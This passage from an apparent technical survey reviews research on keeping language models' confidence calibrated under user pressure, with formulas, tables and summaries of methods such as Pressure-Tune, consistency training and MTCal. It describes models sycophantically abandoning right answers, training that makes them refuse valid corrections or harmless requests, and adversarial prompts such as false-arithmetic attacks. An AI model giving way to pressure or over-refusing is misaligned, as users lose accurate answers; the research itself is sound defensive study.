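Measured accuracy gives a calibrated confidence target for the model that was measured, whether or not that model changes its answers under pressure. Further training can make the target out of date. If the model learns to keep its answers, its accuracy under pressure rises from 30% towards 60%, so the developer has to keep measuring it.

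The target that moves only with evidence follows Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{c_0}{1-c_0}\times\frac{P(\text{message}\mid\text{answer right})}{P(\text{message}\mid\text{answer wrong})}.$$

If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, the last fraction is 1 and the confidence stays at 60%. If the user instead sends a source that is three times as likely to turn up when the answer is wrong, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5 and the confidence falls to 33%. *BASIL* (2025) uses similar reasoning to measure how far a user's opinion moves the log of the model's odds, and whether the move takes the model further from the Bayesian answer.

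This is the best target in principle, and it equals the neutral confidence when the message carries no information. It is misleading when the developer gets the fraction wrong, for example by treating an invented statistic as real. Any error in $c_0$ also carries over to the target.

### Lower confidence on attacked images

Two older methods from image classification show what lowering confidence can achieve. An attacker changes an image's pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the classifier mislabels it. Standard adversarial training shows the classifier such images and trains it to assign full confidence to the correct label.

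Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argued that this demand makes the protection too narrow, because full confidence on altered images doesn't extend sensibly to attacks outside the training set. They made the target fade towards equal probability for all $K$ classes as the change $\delta$ gets larger:

$$\text{target}=\lambda\cdot\text{correct label}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}.$$

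Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed in training, and they set $\rho=10$. With ten classes, the target for the correct label is 100% on an unchanged image, 41% when the largest change is a tenth of $\epsilon$, and about 10% when it is half of $\epsilon$.

The classifier then rejects any image on which its confidence is too low. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of correctly classified normal images pass. The table gives error rates among the images that pass, for photographs of house numbers:

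| Attack | Standard adversarial training | Fading target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| The kind used in training | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| The same kind, twice as large | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| A different kind (limits the total change instead) | 99.4% | 29.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the fading target did slightly worse than standard training against the attack used in training (68.4% versus 62.7%), but again did much better against the different kind of attack.

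Despite its name, the method uses low confidence as a signal to reject an image, not as an estimate of accuracy. Qin, Wang and colleagues later measured the method's calibration on normal images in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Its expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 was 8.0 points, compared with 6.1 for an ordinary classifier.

Qin and colleagues trained only on normal images, but first used attacks to measure how small a change would fool a classifier on each one. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. Ordinary classifiers were generally most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack, although on ImageNet, a much larger set, they were fairly well calibrated on the very easiest.

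Their method builds on label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards a target below 100% for the correct label. They gave each group $r$ its own target $\tilde p_r$ and adjusted it after every pass through the training data:

$$\tilde p_r\leftarrow\tilde p_r-\alpha\,(\text{conf}_r-\text{acc}_r).$$

The confidence and accuracy come from held-out images that are about as easy to attack, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a group has 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, its target falls by $0.1\alpha$. Adjusting the targets this way reduced ECE from 2.5 points to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 6.1 to 2.3 on CIFAR-100. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a smaller network's ECE fell from 16.7 points to 6.4.

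Qin and colleagues' method is the better one to adapt for language models. It uses attacks to find where the classifier is fragile, and measured accuracy to set how far its confidence should fall. A developer could use pushback to find answers that a language model gives up easily, then check whether its confidence in them is too high when it is asked without pressure. The fading target is harder to adapt because "I am sure you are wrong" has no equivalent of pixel distance, and an assistant can't reject every user who objects.

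### When pushback improves the answers

Using neutral confidence as the target assumes that a bare objection doesn't change the model's accuracy unless the model gives way. But an objection can also make a model reconsider its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question immediately, and the user always replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". Lee varied how much the model could write before its final answer.

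Let $a$ be the accuracy before the objection, $k$ the share of right answers that the model abandons, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,k,$$

so pushback helps when $a<r/(r+k)$. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the results were:

| Longest reply allowed | Accuracy before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
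|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With long replies, accuracy rose to about 72%, so a model that still reported a neutral confidence of 66% would be underconfident by about 6 points.

Smaller models may not benefit from pushback. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers to trivia questions under pushback, and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, pushback at these rates would reduce accuracy for any model that started above about 23%.

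The user in Lee's experiment supplied no information, so the improvement must have come from the model's own reasoning. A fairer way to measure neutral confidence would be to give the model the same room to reconsider without telling it that it is wrong. Lee didn't include such a run, so it's unclear whether the objection added anything to the effect of a longer reply.

### Telling pressure from evidence

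If the target should move only with evidence, someone has to decide what counts as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. This matters because a model can have good evidence for a wrong answer or be given a true claim without support.

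Agreement among other people or models is a difficult case. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) gave four open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers, but no reasoning, from six invented peers. In the baseline, three peers chose the right answer and the other three chose different wrong ones.

When all six agreed on the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones, up from 32.7%. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

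How much the models should have changed their confidence depends on facts they didn't have. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer to a question with two options, and six peers who are each right 60% of the time choose the other option. The peers' messages could be identical whether they worked independently or copied one another. If they worked independently, each answer divides the model's odds by 1.5, and its confidence should fall to 26%. If five of them copied the sixth, the six answers count as one, and its confidence should fall only to 73%.

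Asking a model to reflect doesn't solve this problem. In the experiments of Qu and colleagues, an extra reflection step reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the peers were wrong, but also helpful changes from 52.7% to 33.4% when all the peers were right. The models' stated confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. They were slightly less confident after changing their answers to join a unanimous group than after changing them in the baseline, so a model can adopt a group's answer without becoming surer of it.

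Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, measure the effects of evidence and pressure separately by varying each one while the other stays fixed. They wrote 36 scenarios in fields such as medicine, finance and engineering. Each has a proposition such as "The patient should receive antibiotics", and four versions:

| | No directional pressure | Someone pushes for a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant new fact | Baseline | Pressure alone |
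| Relevant new fact | Evidence alone | Both |

To keep the messages comparable, the version without evidence still contains a remark that leans the same way, and the version without pressure still mentions the person involved. The effect of pressure is the average difference between the right and left columns, and the effect of evidence is the average difference between the rows.

The results depended on what Guo and Cui asked the model for. When Qwen3-8B had to support or oppose the proposition, evidence shifted its answer about three times as far as pressure did. When it had to recommend an action, pressure shifted its answer and evidence had no clear effect. Llama 3.1 8B's stated probabilities moved an average of 8.6 points in the opposite direction to the pressure. A training target for confidence could therefore leave a model's recommendations open to pressure.

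Guo and Cui also told the models not to give in to pressure. For Gemma 3 12B, this lowered the average movement towards the pressured conclusion by 9.0 points, but the average size of its movements, ignoring direction, rose by 6.7 points. Some of its movement had turned into a reaction against the user. A test that counted only agreement with the user would record this as an improvement, although the model's confidence had become less stable. (The test of instructions used only 12 scenarios, so these figures are rough.)

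The scenarios have no known correct probability, so they can show that a model changed its estimate but not whether the change was the right size. A calibration test would need the same four versions of questions with known answers.

### How resistance becomes stubbornness

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed early on that training a model to resist bad advice can also make it reject good advice. They had two small models debate trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn, so each conversation branched into a tree. A reply's score was the number of right answers in it and in the replies that followed from it. They paired high-scoring replies with low-scoring alternatives and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method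 for learning from such pairs.

One version of the training data contained only examples of resisting wrong advice, and another only examples of accepting right advice. A balanced version contained equal numbers of both. For Llama 3.1 70B, the results were:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
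| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

After resist-only training, this model accepted almost no corrections. It also got no better at keeping its right answers, probably because some training runs produced models that refused to answer at all. The two smaller models did get better at resisting pressure, but they also accepted far fewer corrections.

"Are you sure?" tests can hide the accuracy lost through resist-only training. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% after the question. After resist-only training, the question barely changed accuracy, but only because accuracy was already down to 44% before the question. With balanced training, it stayed at 73%.

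The smaller Llama model with balanced training seemed to compare its own answer with the proposed one. The probabilities it gave to each were enough to predict with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch. This is close to what an evidence-based target requires, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues labelled advice as good or bad by whether its answer was correct, and they didn't measure calibration.

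*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar side effect. After getting a question wrong, models fine-tuned on an anti-sycophancy dataset accepted only 27% to 47% of the user's correct suggestions. The user added "I am not sure" and gave no reason for the suggestion, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

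### The trade-off between resisting and updating

In August 2026, Ma and colleagues tested whether the same damage occurs when the correction comes with real evidence. Their pressure message suggests a specific wrong answer, and their evidence message is a reference note that supports the right one. They also presented the same note as the user's own opinion. Before any extra training, the averages over four datasets were:

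| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with a note | Wrong answers corrected with the note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The models made less use of the same information when it came from the user, even before anyone trained them to resist.

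Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model to keep right answers under pressure. This reduced yielding on every dataset for the two Llama models and Gemma. But in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model also corrected fewer mistakes in at least one evidence condition. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, yielding fell by 33 points and the correction rate fell by about 50 points. For Qwen3-8B, the training failed and yielding increased.

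Training on both kinds of example helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations it didn't improve both behaviours. This may be because the two behaviours rely on many of the same neurons. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. On the factual questions in PopQA, resistance training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's yielding by 42 points and increased its use of evidence by 10.

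Current frontier models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted the same suggestion when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as reliable. Half of the suggestions corrected a mistake, and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the reliable source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Telling the models to resist the user lowered their adoption of suggestions from both sources. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic from the user figures alone, but together the figures suggest that it is reluctant to change its answer whoever makes the suggestion, and that Sonnet 5 changes its answer too easily.

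### Pressure and evidence in the same prompt

Real users often supply information and push for a conclusion at the same time. In October 2026, He, Xu and colleagues, in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), introduced CoPE-Bench, which tests each question in six versions:

- the neutral question
- the user asserts the right answer
- the user asserts a wrong answer
- a passage supports the right answer
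- a passage supports a different answer
- the user asserts a wrong answer while a passage supports another one

In the last version, the model's original answer, the user's answer and the passage's answer all differ, so the reply shows which one the model followed. The test set has 300 questions, and He and colleagues score a model only on those it answers correctly in the neutral version.

They compared several ways of changing a model's behaviour without training it. Their own method asks the model which words are pressure and which are relevant information, then reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were:

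| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Followed the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Filtering the prompt | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Strengthening the effect of context | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| Adjusting attention to pressure and information separately | 6.0% | 60.2% |

Filtering made the model less sycophantic and more stubborn, while strengthening context did the reverse. Pressure also made the unmodified model less likely to follow a conflicting passage. It did so 57% of the time when the passage appeared alone, but only 44% when the user also asserted a wrong answer.

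CoPE-Bench's conflicting passages are false by design, and the benchmark counts following them as correct, so a model that rightly distrusts a false passage gets a worse score. He and colleagues also scored only the answers. To get confidence targets from the benchmark, a developer would have to decide how reliable each passage is and set the targets accordingly.

### Why the user must not always be wrong

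If the user is wrong in every training example, the model can earn the full reward by never changing its answer. It gets no extra reward for distinguishing a bare objection from evidence, such as an encyclopedia entry.

A reward for calibrated confidence makes this worse. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$, and the training data include objections to a share $s$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. After an objection, the honest confidence is

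$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)w}.$$

For questions on which the model is right 60% of the time, the choice of examples changes the correct report completely:

| Answers that the user objects to in training | Confidence that training rewards |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 100% |
| The same share of right and wrong answers | 60% |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong answers | 50% |
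| 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones | 27% |
| Wrong answers only | 0% |

If users in the training data object only to right answers, an objection is a sign that the model is right, and even training with a proper scoring rule will lead it to report 100% confidence whenever a user objects.

Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers keeps a model from learning to disagree every time, which is why *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) pairs each wrong opinion from the user with a right one. But equal numbers are a poor choice for training confidence after a bare objection. If the developer balances the examples at every level of difficulty, the honest report is 50% on easy and hard questions alike, and the model's confidence stops varying with difficulty.

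The developer can avoid this by choosing at random which answers to challenge, before checking whether they are right. Challenged answers will then be right about as often as other answers of the same difficulty, so an objection is no evidence either way and the neutral confidence remains correct. This means rewarding the model for staying at 60% on some wrong answers, unless it finds the mistake by thinking again, because it has no other way to tell them from the right ones.

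Examples with evidence need a different mix:

| Message | Answers that receive it | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bare objection or demand for certainty | A random sample | Same confidence, unless further reasoning finds an error |
| Unsupported suggestion of another answer | Both right and wrong ones | A change that fits how often such suggestions are right |
| Sound evidence | Both right and wrong ones | A large change where the evidence contradicts the answer, and higher confidence where it supports it |
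| Weak or false evidence | Both right and wrong ones | A change that fits the source's reliability |

In training examples, the evidence should sometimes come from a document and sometimes from the user. In the combined training data of Ma and colleagues, pressure always pushed towards a wrong answer and the reference notes always supported the right one. A model could do well on this data by trusting anything labelled as a reference note, without learning to judge the note's content.

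The random sample also assumes that real users object equally often to right and wrong answers. If they instead object to 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a model that was calibrated at 60% should drop to 27% after an objection, and one trained to stay at 60% would be overconfident by 33 points. A developer with records of real conversations could estimate these rates and use them in training, although they may differ between a doctor asking about medicine and a student guessing at trivia.

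## Training on adversarial and pressured questions

Developers usually do adversarial training in rounds. After training a model on the inputs where it does worst, they search for such inputs again, because the retrained model may have new weaknesses. To protect calibration, they have to look for prompts that make the model's confidence wrong as well as prompts that make its answers wrong.

### The search-and-train objective

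For each question $q$, let $S(q)$ be the set of permitted prompts. It contains the plain question and versions with a demand for certainty, an unsupported objection or some other pressure, none of which changes the right answer or adds evidence. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $\ell$ for a loss that grows as the model's confidence gets further from the outcome. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\max_{q'\in S(q)}\ell(\theta;q')\Bigr].$$

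The maximum selects the version of each question that produces the highest loss, and the minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Developers can't try every possible message, so they use the worst one they find in a fixed list, an automated search or another model's suggestions. The loss should also penalise wrong answers. Otherwise the model can get a low loss by learning to give wrong answers and report 0% confidence in them.

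Choosing the worst message separately for each question causes a problem for calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% on neutral questions. An objection lowers its confidence to 40% and a demand for certainty raises it to 80%, but neither changes its answer. The squared errors are:

| Message | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Objection (model reports 40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
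| Demand for certainty (model reports 80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A search for the pressure that causes the largest confidence error would attach an objection to every right answer and a demand for certainty to every wrong one. Training on these pairs with a proper scoring rule would teach the model to report 100% after an objection and 0% after a demand for certainty, because the type of pressure always reveals whether the answer is right. The next search would then attach objections to wrong answers and demands for certainty to right ones, and training could alternate between the two patterns without converging.

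One way to avoid this is to choose a single message $m$ for a whole group $G$ of similar questions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{G}\,\max_{m}\;\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{q\in G}\ell(\theta;q,m).$$

Each message is then paired with right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. In the example, both messages have an average loss of 0.28, compared with 0.24 for the neutral question, and the model can reach 0.24 only by reporting 60% whatever the user says. Developers would have to form the groups without looking at which answers were right. This version is a proposal, and no test of it has been published.

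### Attacks on a classifier's confidence

Researchers first tried to train against such attacks in image classifiers. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, changed the pixels of images so that a classifier kept its label but reported a different confidence. Their strongest attack lowers confidence on correctly labelled images and raises it on mislabelled ones. If the classifier has accuracy $a$ and chooses among $K$ classes, this attack can raise the expected calibration error (ECE) to at most

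$$a\left(1-\frac1K\right)+(1-a)=1-\frac{a}{K},$$

because the top label always has at least $1/K$ of the probability. With 100 classes, that is close to 100 points. In practice, the attack raised the ECE of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 5 points to 61 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy stayed at 88%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have noticed nothing.

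Obadinma and colleagues then compared several defences, including training on the attacks. The table gives ResNet-50's ECE under attack on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and a set of German traffic signs.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | Caltech-101 ECE | Traffic signs ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 61 points | 40 points | 42 points |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84% | 50 points | 26 points | 32 points |
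| Ordinary adversarial training | 79% | 43 points | 8 points | 16 points |
| Rescaling low confidences upwards | 88% | 22 points | 7 points | 10 points |

Training on calibration attacks helped less than ordinary adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause wrong labels. Rescaling did best and required no retraining. It raises low confidences into a narrow range near the top of the scale, which works here because the classifiers are right on 88% to 97% of images. The same rescaling would make a language model badly overconfident on questions it gets right 40% of the time.

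Ordinary adversarial training can itself damage calibration. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured the ECE of classifiers with and without it, under four attacks that changed confidence but not labels:

| Dataset and training | ECE without an attack | Highest ECE under the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3 points | 19 points |
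| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 21 points | 26 points |
| ImageNet, standard | 4 points | 47 points |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9 points | 14 points |

On ImageNet, adversarial training gave good protection against the smaller of two attack sizes, with a moderate downside. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier was worse calibrated on ordinary images than the standard classifier was under attack.

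Emde and colleagues therefore proposed adversarial calibration training. For each batch of images, they search for the changes $\gamma$ that make calibration worst, then train the classifier to label the changed images correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{label}}(\theta;x+\gamma^{*}),\qquad \gamma^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\gamma\rVert\le\epsilon}L_{\text{calibration}}(\theta;x+\gamma).$$

The search and the training use different losses, so this isn't quite the min-max objective. One version of the search maximises the Brier score. The other maximises an approximation of ECE over the whole batch, which is harder because changing the model's confidence on an image can move that image into a different bin. This version therefore has to choose bins and pixel changes together, though this took only about 3% more computation than standard adversarial training.

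Emde and colleagues used the method to fine-tune classifiers that had already been through adversarial training. They estimated the worst ECE that any change up to a given size could cause. On CIFAR-10, for the largest changes in this comparison, the estimate fell from 56 points to 52 with the Brier search and to 47 with the ECE search. For the smallest changes, it fell only from 10.9 points to about 10. On ImageNet, the improvement was just 1% to 2%. More ordinary adversarial fine-tuning didn't match the gains on CIFAR-10, so the choice of attack mattered, though an error of 47 points is still very large.

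### Hardening a model against false arithmetic

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers applied a similar loop to a language model. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, looked for text that would make a model get one-digit sums wrong. Each round of their "adversarial hardening" went as follows:

1. An attacking model receives a sum with a false result, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and writes an argument for it.
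2. The researchers put the argument into a prompt for the target model, and keep it only if the target gives the wrong answer.
3. They train the target on the collected prompts by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for wrong answers.

The target was a version of PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time. After training, it was much harder to mislead. When the prompt repeated the line "Z=10" after asking for 2 + 2 = Z, the original model immediately chose 10 over 4, whereas the trained one did so only once the prompt contained thousands of copies. The training also weakened attacks that the researchers had written by hand and kept out of the training data, except for one that used a philosophical argument. But changing the last few characters of the prompt from "Z=" to "2+2=", or the reverse, was sometimes enough to make an attack work again.

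Training sets of 500 to 30,000 attacks gave about the same accuracy on held-out attacks, although the model overfitted sooner on the smaller sets. Progress on the attacks slowed after about 500 steps, and after about 1,000 steps the model suddenly got much worse at copying a short string after seeing two examples. Scores on most other tasks fell slightly or levelled off, but they fell sharply on naming films from emoji and on the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA. Freeman and colleagues also left the target model untrained and had a second model revise its answers according to written rules, such as "Ignore confusing details". This worked almost as well as hardening.

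The experiment didn't measure calibration, and one-digit sums would be a poor test of it. A competent model gets nearly all of them right, so a model that learned to report 100% confidence on every prompt would look well calibrated. The researchers also collected the attacks before training started, so the training data covered the original model's weaknesses but none of those that appeared during training.

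### Pressure-Tune

Pressure-Tune uses pressure that is closer to what a real user might write. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) built 11,190 conversations from the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. In each conversation, the assistant answers correctly, and the user objects and proposes a randomly chosen incorrect option.

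The target response explains why the user's option is wrong and repeats the right answer. The researchers got these explanations from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, after telling it which answer was correct. They then trained smaller models on the explanations with supervised fine-tuning.

To test the result, they asked each model a question without pressure, then had the user suggest a wrong option. If the model's first answer was wrong, the user suggested a different wrong one. The arrows in the table show the change from before to after training.

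| Model | Accuracy without pressure | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers replaced by the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% → 90% | 98% → 42% | 100% → 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% → 81% | 99% → 32% | 100% → 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% → 77% | 92% → 12% | 100% → 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76% → 76% | 93% → 62% | 98% → 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85% → 85% | 45% → 1% | 90% → 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% → 91% | 65% → 19% | 97% → 45% |

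All six models gave in to pressure less often, and only Llama 3.1 8B lost any noticeable accuracy. The training helped some models more than others against another kind of pressure, in which the user states a wrong belief in the original question ("I am a geographer, and I believe the answer is B"). Accuracy on such prompts rose from 5% to 45% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 53% to 59% for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 90% on plain questions.

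Training also made a change of answer a fairly good sign that the model's first answer was wrong, although the new answer was wrong too. Before training, Qwen3-4B abandoned 450 right answers and 156 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the abandoned answers were wrong. After training, it abandoned only 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so four out of five were wrong.

The user's suggestion is wrong in all of these tests, so a model that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score. Zhang, Jia and colleagues conclude that their models still respond to valid feedback, but these results can't show that. In other experiments, similar training often made models resist correct suggestions too.

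They report no calibration results either, and there are reasons to expect overconfidence. The user in the training data objects only to right answers, which can teach a model to treat an objection as proof that it is right. The training conversations also always put the right answer in the assistant's turn, so on some questions the model learns to defend an answer it would not have given, in the confident style of a stronger model that had seen the answer key. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was already overconfident in its own answers when they were visible, and this training might make that worse.

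### Consistency training

In consistency training, the developer records how a model responds to a plain question, then trains it to respond the same way when the prompt also contains a misleading hint. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer. At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). One matches the model's written outputs, an approach Chua and colleagues introduced earlier, and the other matches its internal activity.

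For the output version, let $y$ be the model's response to the plain question and $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities that the model assigns during training. The loss is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\text{question with hint}).$$

This loss has a useful property for calibration. If the developer samples $y$ from the original model's own probabilities $\pi_0$, the average loss is lowest when

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid\text{question with hint})=\pi_0(y\mid\text{plain question})\quad\text{for every }y.$$

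Suppose the original model answers a plain question with A 60% of the time and B 40%. About 60% of the sampled targets are then A, and the trained model does best by keeping the token probability of A at 60% despite the hint. If the developer recorded only the most likely response, every target would be A, and training would push the probability of A towards 100%. The sampling method therefore strongly affects calibration, though it might make little difference to how often the model agrees with the user.

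The activation version compares the numbers inside the model. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the activity after layer $l$ at token $t$. The loss is the average over tokens and layers of

$$\bigl\lVert h^{\theta}_{t,l}(\text{question with hint})-h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{plain question})\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $0$ marks the original weights. It covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because matching every position made training unstable. If the match at the end of the prompt were perfect, the model would assign the same probabilities to the first token of its answer in both cases. The later tokens could still differ, since the model can look back at the hint while it writes.

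Before any training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching the activity would help. They copied Gemma 2 2B's activity on the plain question into its processing of the same question with a hint. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Training raised it only to 64%.

The training questions came from ARC and two other sets, with an added user who preferred a wrong answer, and the models were tested on MMLU. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions of the training reduced sycophancy by similar amounts without lowering accuracy on plain questions. Accuracy rose slightly in two of the Gemma models after output training. Using the model's own responses as targets seems to matter, since models trained on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, did worse on nearly every comparison. DPO worked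 very well on the smallest model but was the least effective method on Gemini.

Of the methods that retrain the model, this one comes closest to training it to be as confident under pressure as it is on the neutral question. It shares the drawback that any miscalibration on plain questions carries over. It could also cover verbal confidence if both prompts asked for a percentage, since the recorded response would then include the number. Irpan and colleagues didn't try this, and they report sycophancy and accuracy but not calibration.

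Their training data may also contain an unintended clue. The user always prefers a wrong answer, while the target is whatever the model answers without the user's suggestion. If the model is right 80% of the time on questions with four options and spreads its mistakes evenly, the target matches the user's choice only about 7% of the time ($0.2/3$). With randomly chosen suggestions, it would match 25% of the time. A model could therefore lower its loss by avoiding whatever the user suggests. Choosing the suggested option at random, without using the answer key, would remove this clue.

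Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of the prompt. They saw a related side effect when they trained Gemini to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. On one benchmark, output training cut the jailbreak success rate from 68% to 3%, but the model also refused more harmless requests. They didn't test whether training against misleading hints makes a model less willing to use evidence from the user.

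### Training a separate estimator

MTCal trains a small network to estimate whether a language model's current answer is right. Zhang and colleagues developed it after finding that persuasive messages made token probabilities much less reliable. The language model's weights stay frozen, so MTCal doesn't change its answers or its tendency to give way under pressure.

The training data are conversations in which the user tries to persuade the model, with messages drawn at random from a prepared set. At each turn $t$, the researchers sort the model's answers into bins by token probability and work out the accuracy of each bin. That accuracy is the target for every answer in the bin. For $N$ conversations, where conversation $i$ has $T_i$ turns, the loss is

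$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\bigl(\text{acc}_{t,k}-c_{i,t}\bigr)^2,$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is the estimator's confidence and $k$ is the bin that contains the answer. If the model's token probabilities average 90% in one bin at the second turn, but only 55% of the answers there are right, the estimator learns to output 55% for them. It reads the model's final-layer activity, averaged over the tokens, and passes it through two layers.

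The table compares the ECE of the original token probabilities with that of MTCal after one persuasive message.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 → 2.3 points | 21.6 → 6.4 points | 35.0 → 6.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4 → 3.1 points | 24.2 → 5.3 points | 49.5 → 3.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.5 → 9.2 points | 21.1 → 2.3 points | 26.2 → 2.5 points |

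On the first turn, before any pressure, MTCal's ECE was between 4 and 8 points. An estimator trained on trivia questions did nearly as well on the other two datasets as estimators trained on those datasets.

Treating each turn separately was essential. Zhang and colleagues trained another estimator whose targets pooled all the turns. For Llama on trivia questions, its ECE was a respectable 8 points over all conversations but 21 points at the second turn.

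The results provide less evidence about discrimination. MTCal's target depends only on the turn and the bin, so a table that replaced each token probability with the accuracy of its bin would have zero loss on the training data. The loss does not reward the estimator for separating right answers from wrong ones within a bin. Zhang and colleagues report ECE, smoothed ECE and the Brier score. For Llama on trivia questions, the Brier score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. Without an AUROC, it is hard to know how much MTCal helps a user decide which answers to check.

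Another of their comparisons suggests that some of the damage can be repaired without training. They took the answer the model gave after persuasion and scored it as a reply to the original question, without the persuasive message. On what appear to be the same trivia questions, the ECE of the token probabilities at the second turn fell from 26 points to 8 for Llama, from 15 to 10 for Gemma, and from 33 to 25 for Qwen. Much of Llama's overconfidence in its new answers apparently came from having an argument for them in its context.

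MTCal's score is also separate from what the model writes. A user who asks for a percentage in the chat still gets the model's own figure, unless the developer displays the estimator's score. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models.

Zhang and colleagues also built ConfChat, which uses MTCal's confidence score to change the answers. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens and averages each one's probability with that score. In later turns, it also adds in the scores from the first turn, which makes the model less likely to drop an answer it was confident in. ConfChat kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable as the persuasion continued, but it slows generation because the estimator has to score several candidates for every token.

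### Using distraction to correct ordinary confidence

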